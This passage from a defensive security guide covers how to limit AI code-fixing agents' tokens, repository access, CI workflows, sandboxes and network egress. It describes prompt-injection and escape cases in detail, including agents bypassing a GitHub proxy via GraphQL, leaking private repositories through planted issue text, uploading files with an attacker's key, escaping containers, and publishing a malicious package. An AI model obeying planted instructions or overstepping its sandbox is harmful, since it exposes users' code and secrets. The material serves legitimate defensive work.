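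Airut gives the agent a substitute token that doesn't work anywhere else, and a proxy replaces it with the real one. In the test, the real token covered two repositories. The proxy also checked the web address of each request, since GitHub's ordinary interface includes the repository's name in the address.

Haulos had Claude attack this setup every night. After several rounds, Claude created an issue in a third repository through GraphQL, another GitHub interface, where every request goes to the same address and the request body identifies the repository. The proxy didn't read the body, so it added the real token and forwarded the request. GitHub accepted it because the third repository was public, and any logged-in account or app can open an issue on a public repository. A hijacked agent could have used the same route to publish private code.

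Haulos couldn't block GraphQL because GitHub's command-line tool relies on it. Airut's proxy now inspects GraphQL requests and rejects any that involve other repositories. It can also forbid particular actions, such as creating issues.

A person is likely to pay more attention to one request to approve a finished patch than to dozens of requests along the way. If the operator has the broker ask a person before each use of the token, that person soon stops reading the requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

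Holding the model key in a proxy has a similar weakness. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the model proxy in Agentic Workflows doesn't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in its container. A malicious install script might therefore use the model at the company's expense without ever seeing the key. The proxy would need a spending limit to contain the cost.

A broker also has to check for credentials that belong to someone else. Outsiders reported a flaw of this kind in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork has to contact to work. Anthropic changed the proxy to reject any request that doesn't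 carry the session's own token.

### Are GitHub's tokens too coarse for agents?

Haulos argues that the problem is GitHub's tokens as much as any particular proxy. GitHub designed them assuming that any logged-in user should be able to use public repositories. That makes sense for people, but it gives a hijacked agent millions of places to publish what it has read. Restricting an installation token to two private repositories doesn't remove this access. A personal access token can be worse, because it may let the agent create a new public repository and copy private code into it.

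Haulos also raises the problem that Goel calls privilege amplification, because a push can start a workflow with far more access than the agent has. No token setting can allow a push while preventing the pushed code from running anywhere sensitive. A company has to prevent that separately, by controlling which workflows start and which secrets they can use.

Haulos has an interest in this argument, since Airut competes with other ways of giving agents access to GitHub. But GitHub's documentation supports part of it. Even a fine-grained token for a single private repository can read every public repository on GitHub, and the documentation describes no way to turn this off. Haulos concedes that leaking data through public issues is probably not the biggest security gap for most companies.

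A smarter proxy only partly solves the problem. Each new check adds code that may have its own flaws, as Haulos acknowledges. Anthropic saw this with Cowork, where the established isolation software held up but the proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed.

GitHub has responded by keeping write tokens away from the agent. It has also stopped requiring personal access tokens for Agentic Workflows and now uses tokens tied to each run, according to *GitHub removes PAT requirement for agentic workflows*. A company therefore no longer has to run its agents on an employee's token.

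### Submitting the fix after the agent has stopped

In Agentic Workflows, the agent proposes a change, and a separate job checks the proposal and submits it once the agent has finished. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, states the requirement formally. Slightly simplified, it says that at every moment while the agent runs:

credentials the agent can access ∩ credentials of the submitting job = ∅

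In other words, the two sets never overlap. The draft does allow the agent a token that can only read. The fix to the upload function would go through five steps:

1. GitHub checks that the person who started the run is allowed to do so. It also cleans up the text of the issue, for example by removing links to sites that the team hasn't approved.
2. The agent's job starts with read-only access. The agent edits the upload function, runs the tests and saves the change in its own copy of the code. It then requests a pull request through a tool that only writes the request to a file.
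3. Ordinary software exports the change as a patch, masks any of the workflow's secrets it finds in the output and stores the result. The agent's job then ends.
4. In a new job, another AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code in the patch. It has no write access, and if it reports a threat, the whole run stops.
5. The submitting job starts, with permission to write code and pull requests. It checks the request against the team's limits, applies the patch to a new branch of a fresh copy, pushes the branch and opens a draft pull request.

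If someone changes the main branch while the agent is working and the change conflicts with the agent's patch, the submitting job applies the patch to the version the agent started from. The pull request then shows the conflict for a person to resolve.

If planted text hijacks the agent while it is editing the function, the agent can't push to the main branch or move a release label, because its job has no token with that permission. It also can't create an issue in another repository, as Claude did in Haulos's test, unless the team has permitted that kind of output. It can still write a back door into the patch, but it stops running before the other jobs examine the patch, so it can't try different requests until one gets through.

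This design suits a fixer well because it normally submits one thing, at the end. A broker is more convenient for an agent that has to interact with GitHub as it works, for instance to read failed test results and push a correction. Agentic Workflows combines the two, using proxies to reach the model and read from GitHub, and a separate job to write to GitHub.

### What can still get through

Some bad patches will pass the checks. The detection agent is also a language model, so planted text could fool it too. The software that masks secrets looks for exact matches, so it would probably miss a secret the agent had encoded. Teams can add conventional scanners to the detection job. In its draft specification, GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce content that looks legitimate but is wrong for the situation, and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

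Running the project's tests also exposes any secrets on the runner to the agent's unreviewed code. Pull requests from Agentic Workflows don't start the tests by default. Teams have to configure this, and GitHub's software can use an additional token to push an empty commit that starts them. Copilot cloud agent avoids the exposure by default because its workflows wait until someone with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run.

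A team's own settings can also remove this protection. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some outputs can merge pull requests automatically, which would remove the human review the draft setting is meant to ensure. Teams can also give the submitting job a custom token. If that token is a classic one covering 300 repositories, a flaw in the submitting software could affect all 300.

Separating the two jobs doesn't restrict what the agent can read. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed an attack it called GitLost, in which an issue on a public repository steered an agentic workflow. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* explains that the workflow could read the targeted company's private repositories and post public comments. An attacker could therefore get private code published without stealing a token or pushing anything. The upload fixer can avoid this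 if it can read only the repository it is repairing.

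## Which repositories, branches and files should it be able to change?

A fixing agent should normally be able to read and change only one repository, push to only one of its branches, and edit only ordinary source files and tests. GitHub can enforce most of this, but each rule can be overridden by certain people or accounts. Code on an unmerged branch may also run before the merge rules apply.

### Why reading needs a limit too

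An agent that can read private code and post in public can leak that code. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an early demonstration. A user had connected Claude to the GitHub MCP server, a program that gives a model tools for working with GitHub. The connection covered several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game.

Researchers at Invariant Labs planted instructions in an issue on a public repository. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, it read the user's private repositories and opened a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read about the user's private projects, salary and plans to move to South America. By default, Claude's desktop app asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users tell it to stop asking.

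GitHub has since made this attack harder. In August 2025, it began blocking calls that would put a detected key or password into a public repository (GitHub, 2025). In December, it added a filter that removes hidden text from issues and pull requests, and an optional lockdown mode for public repositories that withholds text written by people who can't push to them (GitHub, 2025).

Lockdown mode would probably have stopped the demonstration, but users have to turn it on, and it doesn't filter text in private repositories. It has also had flaws. One could let a stranger's text through, though Aikido (2026) lists it as fixed in version 1.0.3. The check for keys and passwords would have missed the user's salary.

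Even with these changes, the agent's token determines which repositories it can read. Invariant Labs suggests that once an agent has used one repository, software should block its calls to any other for the rest of the session. The company sells a product that enforces such rules, but a harness can do much the same by starting a new session for each fix, with a token that can access only the repository being fixed.

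### Who enforces each limit

The table shows who enforces the usual limits and who can get around them.

| Limit | Who enforces it | Who can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Install the fixer's app on selected repositories | GitHub | An organisation owner, by adding repositories |
| One repository per task | The harness, by requesting a narrow token | Anyone who controls the harness or has the app's private key |
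| Work in a fork | GitHub | A maintainer who gives the fixer access to the original |
| Work in a mirror | The company's own copying software | Anyone who controls that software |
| One dedicated branch | The service that pushes for the agent | Anyone who obtains that service's token |
| Branch protection | GitHub | Anyone on the rule's bypass list, and administrators who can change the rule |
| Required owners for certain files | GitHub, at the merge | The same people, or an owner who approves carelessly |
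| Path rules | GitHub at the push, or the harness before it | Anyone on the bypass list, or anyone who controls the harness |

A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. An agent that works in a fork doesn't need write access to the original, and GitHub normally runs the tests on the fork's pull requests without the original's secrets. A mirror is a copy that the company keeps up to date, often on a separate server. A mirror can separate the agent from the original completely, but someone has to transfer the finished patch to the original.

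If the fixer pushes to the original repository, that repository needs branch protection, because the fixer's token could otherwise change the main branch. A sensible rule requires a pull request, passing tests and an approval that lapses if anyone pushes new code. Teams should also protect release labels, since the hijacked agent in Isbarov and colleagues' experiment moved one to unreviewed code. These rules don't apply to a fixer on their bypass list. A company may have added an automated account to that list years ago so that a release script could push, and a fixer that uses the same account is also exempt.

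Until recently, anyone with write access could dismiss a required review that was blocking a merge, according to the newsletter Main Branch. Administrators can now choose who can dismiss these reviews.

A company that builds its own fixer also has to decide whether the developer who assigns a fix may approve it. Because the fixer's account opens the pull request, GitHub would ordinarily count that developer as an independent reviewer. If the repository requires only one approval, the developer, or someone who has stolen the developer's account, could request a change and approve it alone. Requiring two approvals means another person must approve the change too.

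### Files that need stricter rules

Some files can turn a small edit into much wider access.

| File | What a malicious edit could do | Does the upload fix need to change it? |
|---|---|---|
| CI/CD workflow | Run commands on a runner and request the repository's secrets | No |
| Build script or package settings | Run commands whenever someone builds or installs the program | No |
| Dependency lockfile, which records the exact version of every package | Install a malicious package | No |
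| Ownership rules, in a file called CODEOWNERS | Remove a required reviewer from later pull requests | No |
| Agent instructions, such as AGENTS.md | Influence every agent that later works on the project | No |
| `copilot-setup-steps.yml` | Run commands before Copilot starts its next task | No |

The last file lets a team customise Copilot's working environment (GitHub, 2026). If an attacker got a change to this file merged, they could affect later Copilot sessions without planting text for the model to read.

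It is better to let the agent edit ordinary source files and restrict the files in the table, even though the upload fix needs to change only the function's file and its test. Allowing only those two files could produce worse patches. Shen and colleagues showed that agents often patch the place where a program crashes when the cause is elsewhere, and a rule that blocks every other file would force them to do this.

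GitHub can refuse a push that changes listed paths, but only in private and internal repositories. The harness can make the same check on any repository before it submits a patch. Neither check stops the agent from running code on the runner, because the new test is code.

Some fixes do need a restricted file. Replacing a vulnerable package, for instance, usually means changing the lockfile. A team can allow such edits but require approval from a particular group, using a CODEOWNERS file like this:

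```text
/.github/            @acme/security   # workflows and this file
/build/              @acme/security
package.json         @acme/security
package-lock.json    @acme/security
AGENTS.md            @acme/security
```

The ownership file has an effect only if branch protection requires approval from code owners. GitHub reads the file from the branch that would receive the change, so a pull request can't remove its own required reviewer. Once merged, however, it could remove the required reviewer for later pull requests, so the example also covers the folder that contains the ownership file.

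An AI reviewer can weaken the requirement for approval. GitHub (2026) says Copilot's code reviewer now follows the instructions in a repository's AGENTS.md file. Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let its approvals count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). If someone merges a poisoned AGENTS.md, it could influence the reviewer that approves later changes. The approval setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain paths, which shouldn't include the files in the table.

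### How a pull request can run code before the merge

Rules about merging don't protect the runner, because it usually builds and tests a pull request before anyone approves it. If a hijacked fixer added a malicious line to the upload program's build script, the runner could execute that line without anyone's approval.

How the job started determines what the line can steal. The table combines information from GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* and adnanthekhan's account in *Copilot or Coconspirator*.

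| What starts the job | Which workflow file runs | What the job can access |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | The pull request's version | A read-only token and no other secrets |
| `pull_request`, from a branch in the same repository | The pull request's version | Secrets that the workflow requests, and possibly a token that can write |
| `pull_request_target` | The main branch's version | The repository's secrets, and possibly a token that can write |

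A dedicated branch keeps the agent's work off the main branch, but code on that branch can have more access than code from a stranger's fork would. If the agent can edit workflow files, it can also add a workflow that requests the repository's secrets.

One defence is to store deployment secrets in a GitHub environment, a named set of secrets with its own access rules, and let only the main branch use it. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that GitHub now checks these rules against the version of the code the job runs under. Ordinary tests on a pull request therefore can't use secrets reserved for the main branch. Jobs started by `pull_request_target` still can, because GitHub treats them as running on the main branch.

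GitHub provides `pull_request_target` for tasks such as labelling a stranger's pull request, which need write access but don't need to run the stranger's code. It becomes dangerous if the workflow downloads and builds that code. The security company Socket points out that installing the project's packages or running its test script may be enough to create the danger.

Attackers look for this mistake. In March and April 2026, one campaign sent more than 500 malicious pull requests from six accounts, according to *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も* (三木, 2026). The security company Wiz estimated that fewer than 10% succeeded. Most of the targeted projects had already restricted their workflows and were not harmed.

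GitHub has since tightened its defaults. In June 2026, it released a version of its standard download step that blocks the most common unsafe downloads (GitHub, 2026). Workflows set to a broad version, such as v4, got the protection automatically, but those pinned to an exact version need an update, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) also announces a default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories, scheduled for 2 December 2026.

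Neither change gives much protection when a company runs its own fixer. The download step rejects only code from forks, but a fixer often pushes to a branch of the original repository. The default block doesn't apply to private repositories.

An attacker with write access can steal secrets through a branch that nobody merges, as a theft in November 2026 showed. The attacker used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to look for write access in 61,764 repositories. AndreyEx's *Хакеры взломали 4800 аккаунтов GitHub, чтобы украсть учетные данные*, citing research by Aikido, reports that the attacker stole secrets from at least 1,835 sources. The methods included editing existing workflows, adding new ones on short-lived branches and inserting commands that run when a package is installed. The attacker then reversed the changes and deleted the logs, all in under a minute. This case involved stolen user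 accounts, not fixing agents, but a fixer's token that can push to many repositories would give an attacker a similar opening.

Companies can now let the fixer push code without letting it trigger any workflow. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes the rules for this, which are still in public preview and which administrators can set for a whole company or a single repository. The drawback is that the fixer's pushes no longer start the tests either.

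### GitHub's Copilot cloud agent

Copilot cloud agent combines many of these limits. It can access only the repository where it is working, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. GitHub also makes it follow any branch protection and required checks, and restricts it to a single branch. That branch may be a developer's own. If the developer's tests fail, they can click a button to have Copilot push a fix to that branch, according to GitHub's *One-click fixes for failing Actions with Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

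By default, members of an organisation who have access to the agent can use it in all of the organisation's repositories. GitHub lets the organisation exclude some or all repositories. Only people with write access to a repository can start the agent there.

Copilot can't approve or merge its own pull request, or mark a draft as ready for review. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that a required approval must come from someone other than the person who asked for the change. A company's own fixer may lack this rule, which would let the person who asked for a change also approve it. When an automation starts Copilot on a schedule, GitHub applies the rule to the person who created the automation.

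Copilot's workflows wait for a person's approval by default, but in May 2025 adnanthekhan found a way around this:

1. The attacker opens an ordinary feature request on a public repository, and a maintainer assigns it to Copilot.
2. Within seconds, the attacker edits the request and hides an instruction in a link's address. Copilot reads the edited version, and the attacker then restores the original.
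3. Copilot follows the instruction and adds a workflow to its branch. The workflow uses `pull_request_target` and passes a secret to code that the attacker controls.
4. The attacker opens a pull request against Copilot's branch, which starts the workflow. GitHub required approval only for runs that Copilot triggered, so this one starts immediately.

GitHub blocked the last step of the attack within two days of the report and fixed the flaw involving edited requests in July. It paid a bounty, although it doesn't consider prompt injection alone a vulnerability. In December 2025 it made the attack harder by always taking `pull_request_target` workflows from the main branch. A second flaw that adnanthekhan had reported could still be exploited on 2 December 2025, and its details were withheld from the article.

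The researcher's wider criticism is that GitHub relied on manual approval alone. GitHub gives workflows started by Dependabot a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, but Copilot's workflows can have much greater access once someone approves them. A developer who approves many runs may tire of it and write a script to approve them automatically, which would leave whoever read the original request as the only real check.

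GitHub still requires approval by default but has made the requirement easier to remove. In March 2026, it gave administrators a setting that lets Copilot's workflows start immediately. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for a person's approval slows testing and that some teams may accept the risk. On the settings page, GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

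The criticism is strongest for teams that use that setting, but it applies to others too. With the approval button, a developer has to judge the code before the tests have run. Restricted workflows like Dependabot's would provide the test results without exposing the main secrets. A team can get close to this by keeping secrets out of its test workflow and giving that workflow a read-only token. Before clicking the button, the developer then mainly has to check whether Copilot has changed any workflow files.

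Another complaint in the article is that makers of other coding agents can't have GitHub hold back their agents' workflows as it does Copilot's. The new rules on who can start workflows partly address this, since they can also restrict other companies' apps (GitHub, 2026). But each customer's administrators have to set the rule, and the agent's maker can't build it in.

### When a flaw spans several repositories

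An agent limited to one repository can miss flaws that arise from how programs work together. Suppose a company moves the upload function into a library that 40 services use, and the library relies on each service to check the length first. An agent that can read only the library can't tell which services make the check.

Cloudflare gives its dependency map to a tracing agent, and the agent starts a new search in any repository through which an attacker could reach the flaw. Cloudflare advises teams not to build this until they have more than one important repository.

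Many shared flaws don't require an agent to read so widely. If the library can check the length itself, one agent can fix the flaw there, and a dependency bot can move the services to the new version. An agent has to read all the services when the fix changes what they have to do, or when developers have copied the flawed function into them.

Even then, the agent that reads widely doesn't need to write. The tracing agent could read all 41 repositories, with no token that can write and no way to post in public, and produce a list of places to fix. The harness would then start a separate agent for each repository, which could access only that one and would open its own pull request. If each repair takes an hour, the exposure is:

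One agent with write access to everything: 41 repositories × 41 hours = 1,681 repository-hours

Separate agents: 41 tasks × 1 repository × 1 hour = 41 repository-hours

The harness should also limit what the tracing agent can write in the list. That agent may have read planted instructions in one repository and confidential code in another. If it can write free text, it could pass the instructions to the repair agents, or the code could end up in a public pull request. The harness can reduce this risk by accepting only fixed fields, such as the repository, file, line number and type of flaw, and checking that each file exists. Each repair agent then has to work out the details from its own repository, which takes longer and may produce some worse fixes.

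When a repair changes how services must call a shared library, the team can usually avoid changing several repositories at once. It can release a version of the library that accepts both the old and new calls, move the services over one at a time, and then remove support for the old calls. Each service stays vulnerable until it has moved, so the team should start with the services that outsiders can reach.

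## What does a disposable environment protect, and what does it leave exposed?

A disposable environment is a container or virtual machine that the harness creates for one task and destroys afterwards. It isolates the code under repair from the company's other systems and stops anything left over from one task from affecting the next. It doesn't protect anything the operator shares with it, and destroying it can't retrieve anything that has already been sent out.

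### Why scanning and patching both need isolation

The find agent and the patch agent both run the target program with an exploit that an agent wrote to make it misbehave. Nobody can be sure how far the effects of an untested exploit will reach.

Anthropic says an ordinary container is enough for an agent that only reads code, but advises teams to run the target software and any exploits against it in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system.

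Isolation also makes results repeatable. During one team's scan, the agent downloaded an old version of a library instead of the one in production, and the scan reported a flaw that came from the old version. An engineer noticed the mistake while reading the agent's transcript. The team now builds its containers with the production version of every package, so the agents that find and verify flaws test the same program an attacker would face.

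### From clean image to destruction

Suppose the harness has to test a patch to the upload function. The environment goes through four steps:

1. The harness selects an image, a saved copy of the operating system and tools, by its digest. A digest is a fingerprint of the image's contents, so it always refers to the same image, while a label like "latest" can move to a new one. NVIDIA's *Review Sandbox Hardening* describes this step for NemoClaw, the company's sandbox for agents, which by default won't create a sandbox if it can't identify the exact image.
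2. The operator sets up the program with the network on, then saves a snapshot and cuts every connection except the one to the model. Every test starts from this snapshot.
3. The harness copies in the patch and the malformed file. The agent rebuilds the program, runs the tests and tries the file again.
4. The harness copies out the diff, the test results and the logs, then destroys the environment.

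The harness should treat all output from the disposable environment as untrusted, because code running inside could have altered it. For example, a malicious test could print that every test had passed.

The agent needs somewhere to write files while it works. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* suggests making the container's main file system read-only and adding in-memory folders that disappear when the container stops. Another option is an overlay, which saves the agent's changes in a separate layer so that someone can inspect them before applying or discarding them.

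Operators can also mount a folder, which makes part of the host (the machine underneath) appear inside the environment. Some things should never be mounted:

| What the operator mounts | What code inside could do |
|---|---|
| The developer's home folder | Read cloud keys, Git passwords and package-registry tokens |
| The host's root folder | Read, and perhaps change, any file on the machine |
| The container-control socket | Start a new container that can access the whole host |
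| The SSH agent socket | Log in to other machines as the developer |
| A writable folder that more privileged jobs also use | Leave files for those jobs to run |

Even a read-only mount of the project's folder can expose passwords, because developers often keep them in files such as `.env`. Anthropic suggests copying only the source files the agent needs into the environment.

Products don't always follow such a strict list. Docker sells a sandbox that puts each AI agent in its own virtual machine but forwards the developer's SSH agent socket into it. Code inside can't copy the developer's private keys, but it can sign with them, much as a hijacked agent can misuse a token it never sees. A code-fixing tool that submits its patch through a separate job doesn't need that socket.

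### Four ways to isolate an agent

Isolation technologies differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel they expose. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs reach files, memory and devices by sending it requests known as system calls. The strength ratings and costs in the table are Anthropic's.

| Technology | What it shares with the host | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
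| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and the files its rules allow | Good | Very low |
| Ordinary container | The kernel | Depends on the setup | Low |
| gVisor | Limited access to the kernel | Excellent if set up correctly | Almost nothing for pure computation; simple system calls take about twice as long; opening and closing many files can take 10 to 200 times as long |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, and the software that divides it up | Excellent if set up correctly | High in general, though Firecracker, a lightweight version, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory |

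An operating-system sandbox restricts ordinary programs without creating a container. Claude Code's sandbox applies its limits to every shell command and any program it starts, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. A package's install script therefore can't escape the limits by starting another program.

A container has its own view of the files and running programs, but its system calls go straight to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let malicious code escape. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel. The substitute handles most calls itself, so an attacker would usually have to break gVisor first. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from the host.

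Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the overheads, so they are only a rough guide. The Firecracker figures cover starting the machine, not building a program inside it. The effect of gVisor depends heavily on the program. Suppose a build takes ten minutes, including 30 seconds of opening and closing files, and only that part slows down:

10 times slower: 9.5 + (0.5 × 10) = 14.5 minutes

200 times slower: 9.5 + (0.5 × 200) = 109.5 minutes

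Large programs often consist of thousands of small files, so a team should time its own build before choosing gVisor or rejecting it.

Mistakes in the setup can matter more than the choice of technology. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, in which researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute asked models to escape from containers in 18 scenarios. The models succeeded when the container had extra privileges, a writable folder from the host or access to Docker's control socket. They didn't solve the scenarios that required attacking the kernel. The models did better with a larger budget, which is a reason for caution with a fixing agent that works for hours. These results are from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

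### How Anthropic's harness separates its agents

By default, Anthropic's harness won't run the target's code outside gVisor, so someone trying the harness on a laptop can't easily expose their own files to its exploits. Ordinary software enforces this restriction, so planted text can't bypass it by persuading the model.

The harness runs the agents and their targets in gVisor containers, although Anthropic's guide recommends a virtual machine for targets. gVisor works with ordinary Docker containers, which probably makes it a more convenient default for a demonstration. A team that regularly runs hostile code may want to use a virtual machine for targets, as the guide recommends.

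The find agent and the grader that checks its work run in separate containers, and only the proof of concept passes between them. For the upload flaw, this is the malformed file. The grader starts with a clean copy of the program, so if the find agent has edited the source code to make its exploit work, as Cloudflare's agents did, the exploit should fail in the grader's container.

Giving the grader a separate container keeps out any changes the finder made, but if the upload program has a malicious build script, the script runs again when the grader builds the program. The proof of concept may also be dangerous, so the grader's container needs the same protection as the finder's.

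The risk also depends on the form of the artefact. Only the upload program has to open the malformed file, so instructions hidden in it may never reach the grader's model. If the find agent passes on a written report instead, the model has to read it, including any instructions hidden in it.

The agent can also run separately from the program it attacks. In a talk on securing source code, Anthropic's Eugene Yan gave the example of an order lookup service. The application, its database and its cache each have a Docker image, and the agent sends them web requests from outside. This separation makes it harder for a compromised program to read the agent's files. A patch agent can also run this way if ordinary software in the target's container builds each new version.

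### Containment in Anthropic's own products

Anthropic has used three kinds of isolation in its products, depending on what each agent needs to reach.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so Claude can't work directly on the files there.

Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. Its operating-system sandbox lets commands read files, but allows writing only inside the project's folder and blocks the network by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. But a program outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs in it, and planted text or a careless approval can get a command to run unsandboxed. The default rules also let commands read any credential files on the machine, so a team has to block access to those files.

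Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, so the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the software that directs the agent onto the computer itself and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. Users can let Cowork read a folder, write to it, or write to it without deleting anything.

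Anthropic says that Cowork's virtual machine had access to only the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings folder. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that researchers found the Mac's entire file system mounted inside it, hidden from ordinary users but open to the virtual machine's administrator account. An agent that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine could read and change the user's files. The article describes the flaw as "patched", but also says that Anthropic issued no fix and that people who run Cowork locally are still exposed. Newer versions run in the cloud by default.

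A vulnerability fixer can usually follow the claude.ai design because it needs a copy of the repository but has little use for the other files on a developer's computer.

### Shared runners, caches and control sockets

A self-hosted runner is a CI/CD machine that the company operates itself. If it stays on between jobs, files and running programs from one job can remain during the next. A malicious test in the upload project could replace the runner's compiler, and the next job might use that compiler to build a release.

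Agents can have the same problem. According to Kubernetes, an open-source project for running containers across many machines, each worker in Anthropic's reference setup for companies that host their own Claude workers runs for a long time, holds a key, and uses one folder for all its sessions. The Kubernetes alternative keeps a pool of fresh sandboxes ready, and a small dispatcher that never runs untrusted code assigns sessions to them. A code-fixing tool's harness should also destroy each sandbox after one task instead of returning it to the pool.

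Even fresh runners can pass files to each other through a shared cache, like the one that linked Cline's issue-sorting and publishing jobs. A job that runs unreviewed code can safely read a cache that only trusted jobs write to, but it should never write to a cache that a trusted job reads.

The container-control socket accepts commands for the Docker daemon, the background program that creates containers. An operator might mount the socket in an agent's container so that the agent can build the container image for a patched service. But code that can send commands to the host's daemon can usually take over the host, even if its own container is tightly restricted.

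Kubernetes recommends a policy that forbids mounting any host folder, including the one that holds this socket. The policy also withholds the tokens that would let a sandbox send commands to the system that manages all the containers. If the agent needs to build containers, it can have a separate daemon. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* explains that Docker runs this daemon inside the agent's virtual machine, where it can't access the host's containers.

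### What deletion doesn't undo

Destroying the environment removes the files and programs inside it, but some kinds of damage remain:

| What happened before deletion | What remains | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pushed a bad commit | The commit and anything built from it | Revert it, then rebuild and redeploy |
| A secret leaked | The attacker's copy | Revoke the secret and check how it was used |
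| Malicious code changed a shared cache | Altered files that later jobs may load | Clear the cache and rebuild whatever used it |
| The next stage accepted a malicious file | Copies in that stage and beyond | Withdraw the file and trace where it went |
| Planted text entered the agent's saved memory | Instructions that load in later sessions | Restore an approved version |

The last row applies to any agent that keeps notes or instruction files between tasks. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents save more between sessions. Docker's sandbox, for example, can share a writable store of skills (saved instructions for agents) through the host. A fixer that needs such a store should have a read-only copy, and a person should approve any additions.

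An agent can also leave behind a file that runs later on a different machine. Anthropic received reports that a repository's settings could make Claude Code run a command at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading those settings. But if a sandboxed agent changes a build script in a shared folder and the developer then runs it outside the sandbox, the script has the developer's full access.

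Malicious software can spread before anyone shuts down its source. Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* describes a supposedly isolated security test in which a Claude model published a malicious package on a public registry, where outside systems downloaded it before anyone noticed.

Each new environment can also download the same bad software. Docker describes the compromise of Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner. CI/CD pipelines that requested its GitHub component by version tag ran altered code that none of their owners had reviewed. A disposable runner would have downloaded that code just as a permanent one would. Pipelines that requested a known commit instead of a tag would have avoided the altered code.

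Deleting the environment can make an incident harder to investigate, because it destroys evidence. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) examines Anthropic's hosted agents, which run in disposable gVisor containers but keep the record of each session outside them, so a hijacked agent can't edit the record of its own actions. Customers can still delete the record, so Pluto Security advises companies to archive sessions and restrict who can delete them.

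A team also needs to watch what happens during the run. The isolation that contains Cowork also prevents a company's usual security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Slower builds and unrealistic tests

Developers may object that a fresh environment for every patch wastes time on downloads and setup. Snapshots avoid most of that work. Suppose setup takes 12 minutes, testing a patch takes 3 and the fixer has 80 patches to test:

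Setting up each time: 80 × (12 + 3) = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours

Reusing one snapshot: 12 + (80 × 3) = 252 minutes, or 4.2 hours

Loading the snapshot adds a little time to each test, and the team has to rebuild the snapshot when the packages change. Keeping fresh sandboxes ready can hide some of the remaining delay, and running several at once shortens the total time. These steps don't speed up the build itself, so a program that opens many small files may still run faster in a virtual machine than under gVisor.

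A program may behave differently in isolation than it does in production. Anthropic warns that leaving out a database or message queue can hide real flaws, while leaving out a firewall can produce reports of flaws that nobody could exploit. Testing without the services a program connects to would probably also fail to show when a patch breaks those connections.

The usual remedy is to build a closer copy of production, with the same package versions and security settings but invented data and separate passwords. Chainguard builds each application as it ships and replays every finding in a fresh environment until it works every time, according to Help Net Security. Connecting the sandbox to the real database would make the tests more realistic but would also give the exploit access to customers' data.

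Some systems can't be copied because they depend on too many outside services. For these, Anthropic suggests that teams start by having the model search the source code without running it, and allow more time to verify what it finds. Patches still need testing, so after review the company can release a patch to a small part of production first, where engineers can watch for broken connections and quickly undo it.

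## How far can network limits stop code and secrets from leaving?

Destroying an environment can't bring back data that code inside it has already sent, so network limits have to block the transfer before it happens. They can stop that code from contacting an arbitrary server, but they are much weaker against data that leaves through a destination the agent is allowed to use. An agent that calls a hosted model needs at least one such destination.

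### Refusing everything by default

Egress is network traffic leaving an environment. A default-deny egress rule lets the environment contact only the destinations on an allowlist. A list of forbidden destinations would offer little protection, because an attacker can set up a new address in minutes.

The rule works regardless of why the data is leaving. It could have stopped Claude from sending out an employee's cloud credentials in Anthropic's phishing test, even though the request came from Claude's own user.

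A network rule is harder to get around than a ban on particular commands. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, the guide to an open-source project's agent framework, has Claude Code refuse common download commands, but calls those refusals advisory because another program can make the same network request. The network allowlist applies to every program inside the sandbox.

A default-deny policy should cover more than web traffic. In Docker's sandbox for agents, every outgoing TCP connection, the kind that web requests and remote logins use, must pass through a proxy on the host. The sandbox blocks other protocols by default.

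### One request on its way out

Suppose the agent is testing a patch to the upload function, and a script in the image library tries to send a file to `collect.example`. In a container set up along the lines of Anthropic's deployment guide, the request would go like this:

1. The script looks up the name to find the server's numerical address. The container has no network connection of its own, so the lookup fails.
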